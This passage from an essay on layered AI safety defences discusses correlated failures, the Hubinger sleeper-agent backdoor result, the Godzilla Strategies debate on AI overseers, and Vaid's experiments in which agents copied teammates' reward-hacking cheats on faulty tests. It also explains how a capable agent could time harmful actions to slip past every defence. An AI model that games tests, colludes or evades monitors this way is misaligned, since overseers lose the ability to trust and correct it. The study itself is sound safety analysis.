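| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Good behaviour learned in training does not carry over safely to new situations | All except Scientist AI | |

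Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training share the most failure conditions. Five conditions could make all three fail, and the entries for AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are identical. According to Dung and Mai, the three overlap because they all use feedback to adjust a model that has already learned most of its abilities. They are also the cheap techniques, and a company that stacks them may get much less protection than it would expect from the number of layers.

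Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. Only the last condition in the table clearly threatens both, and Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them. It is uncertain whether they can be combined in practice, because nobody had yet built debate into the training of a leading model.

These verdicts are reasoned judgements, and Dung and Mai call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". A technique is listed under a condition if it has any real chance of failing, whether that chance is 2 percent or 90 percent, so the table can't provide an error correlation. Some verdicts are also doubtful. For example, Dung and Mai warn in the text that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but their original table marks it as safe from both.

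Another weakness of the table is that it considers only one condition at a time. Models that fake good behaviour might well collude too. The deception could then make representation engineering fail and the collusion could make debate fail, although neither condition alone defeats both methods.

Dung and Mai cite one relevant experiment, in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) planted a flaw in language models that made them misbehave only when a certain trigger appeared in the request. Human feedback, further training on good answers and training on adversarial examples did not reliably remove the flaw, even in combination. Several techniques therefore shared a failure on a rare input, but because the researchers planted the flaw, the result doesn't show how often such flaws arise on their own.

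### Could a capable system make failures coincide?

Reliability calculations usually treat the timing of failures as random. Some AI safety researchers object that a capable system with a harmful aim might choose when to fail.

Suppose three defences each independently miss 1 percent of situations, so all three miss one situation in a million. A fleet of AI agents makes a million decisions a day. If the agents make a harmful mistake at random once in 1,000 decisions, a mistake gets past all three defences about once in 1,000 days. If the agents instead have a harmful aim and can recognise the situations that all three defences miss, they can act on that aim about once a day. Agents that can create such situations could act more often.

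The 2022 essay *Godzilla Strategies* makes the strongest version of a related objection. It compares using one AI to oversee another to asking Godzilla to protect Tokyo from a bigger monster. It argues that such plans are brittle because people use an AI overseer when they can't spot the problems themselves, so they have no way to notice if the overseer fails.

A reader who worked for a data-storage company disagreed. Storage systems work well although their disks fail all the time, because engineers combine unreliable parts according to a well-understood theory. The reader argued that adding another safeguard to the existing ones is worthwhile, if it is affordable, unless its failures always coincide with theirs. The safeguard can also have almost no power. If an overseer can only send a signal to shut the other system down, people are no worse off when it fails to send the signal than they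 would be without an overseer.

The essay's author replied that storage engineers can rely on a mature mathematical theory that AI safety lacks, and that the failures of many AI detectors would be "extremely highly correlated". Even without deception, detectors that learned from the monitored system's old way of reasoning may all fail at the same time if it starts to reason in a new way. Language-model checkers already tend to accept mistakes that they would make themselves.

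A shutdown signal does little direct harm, as the reader argued, and that is a good reason to add one. But the argument doesn't show how much protection the signal gives. The reader also conceded two indirect dangers: developers may take more risks because they trust the overseer, and if they keep training the system after each shutdown, they may teach it to evade detection.

Layers also make a harmful plan harder to carry out. In the example with three defences, the agents have to recognise the right moment to act and behave well until then. An agent that misjudges the moment exposes itself, and the developers can investigate. The protection is most valuable against systems that are not yet good at predicting the defences around them, and it shrinks as they improve.

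A similar argument took place in 2026 over *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) The essay's author had worked alongside engineers who built sensors for a probe that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. Those engineers knew exactly what each part had to do and in which conditions. Nobody could write such a specification for an AI that founds and runs a company, because much of its value would come from doing things nobody had thought of. It could also work in conditions very different from those of any safe test.

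One commenter, who had a background in reliable computer systems, answered that developers will run a whole data centre of AIs rather than one. If 99.9 percent of them are well behaved, or if each is well behaved 99.9 percent of the time, the task is like building reliable institutions from unreliable people. This is a good argument if the remaining 0.1 percent is spread randomly among the AIs. But "99.9 percent" could also mean a one-in-1,000 chance that the model they all run has a harmful aim, which every AI in the data centre would then share.

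### When agents see each other's work

Modules can also lose their independence while working. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. Agents were told not to write code just to satisfy particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent therefore either failed the test or reported it. In some conditions, the agent could read a record of its teammates' programs, marked to show which ones the system had accepted. The figures below come from several of the experiments, all of which used the model GPT-5.6 Luna.

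| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No other agent's work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted until an audit reversed the decision | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

If three agents each cheat 7 percent of the time independently, at least two of them cheat in 1.4 percent of cases. If each cheats 94 percent of the time after seeing a cheat accepted, at least two cheat in 99 percent of cases. A developer who had tested the agents only one at a time would badly overestimate the group's reliability.

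In the last row of the table, the reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but a third of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. A checker can therefore reject a bad output without stopping it from influencing other modules that can read it.

Cheating also spread without labels. Vaid built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. When honest agents gave no warnings, the share that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over three further rounds. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of those without one.

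These results don't show that the agents acquired a new aim. They may have taken an accepted cheat as permission, or it may just have shown them how to pass the test. The effect carried over to a second problem within the same conversation, where 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that started with an empty record. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent. In the networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. Starting each task with a fresh agent therefore seems to restore much of the lost independence.

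Using a different model can help too. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. But the ranking of models may not be stable. Vaid cites work by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

The experiments covered only programming problems with a faulty test, mostly used one model, and usually began with a cheat that the researcher had planted. The cheating also wasn't a corner-case failure, since 7 percent of agents cheated when working alone. The experiments are strong evidence that shared work can cause shared failures, but they don't show how often this happens in deployed systems.

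The obvious precaution for a developer who relies on a vote is to collect every module's answer before any module sees another's. That conflicts with Christiano's method, in which the policies discuss their proposals before voting. But discussion also lets honest agents warn the others. When a record contained one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated when they received no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two warnings. Warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted the cheat, and 82 percent of agents still cheated after one warning. Vaid therefore recommends that systems label work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before then.
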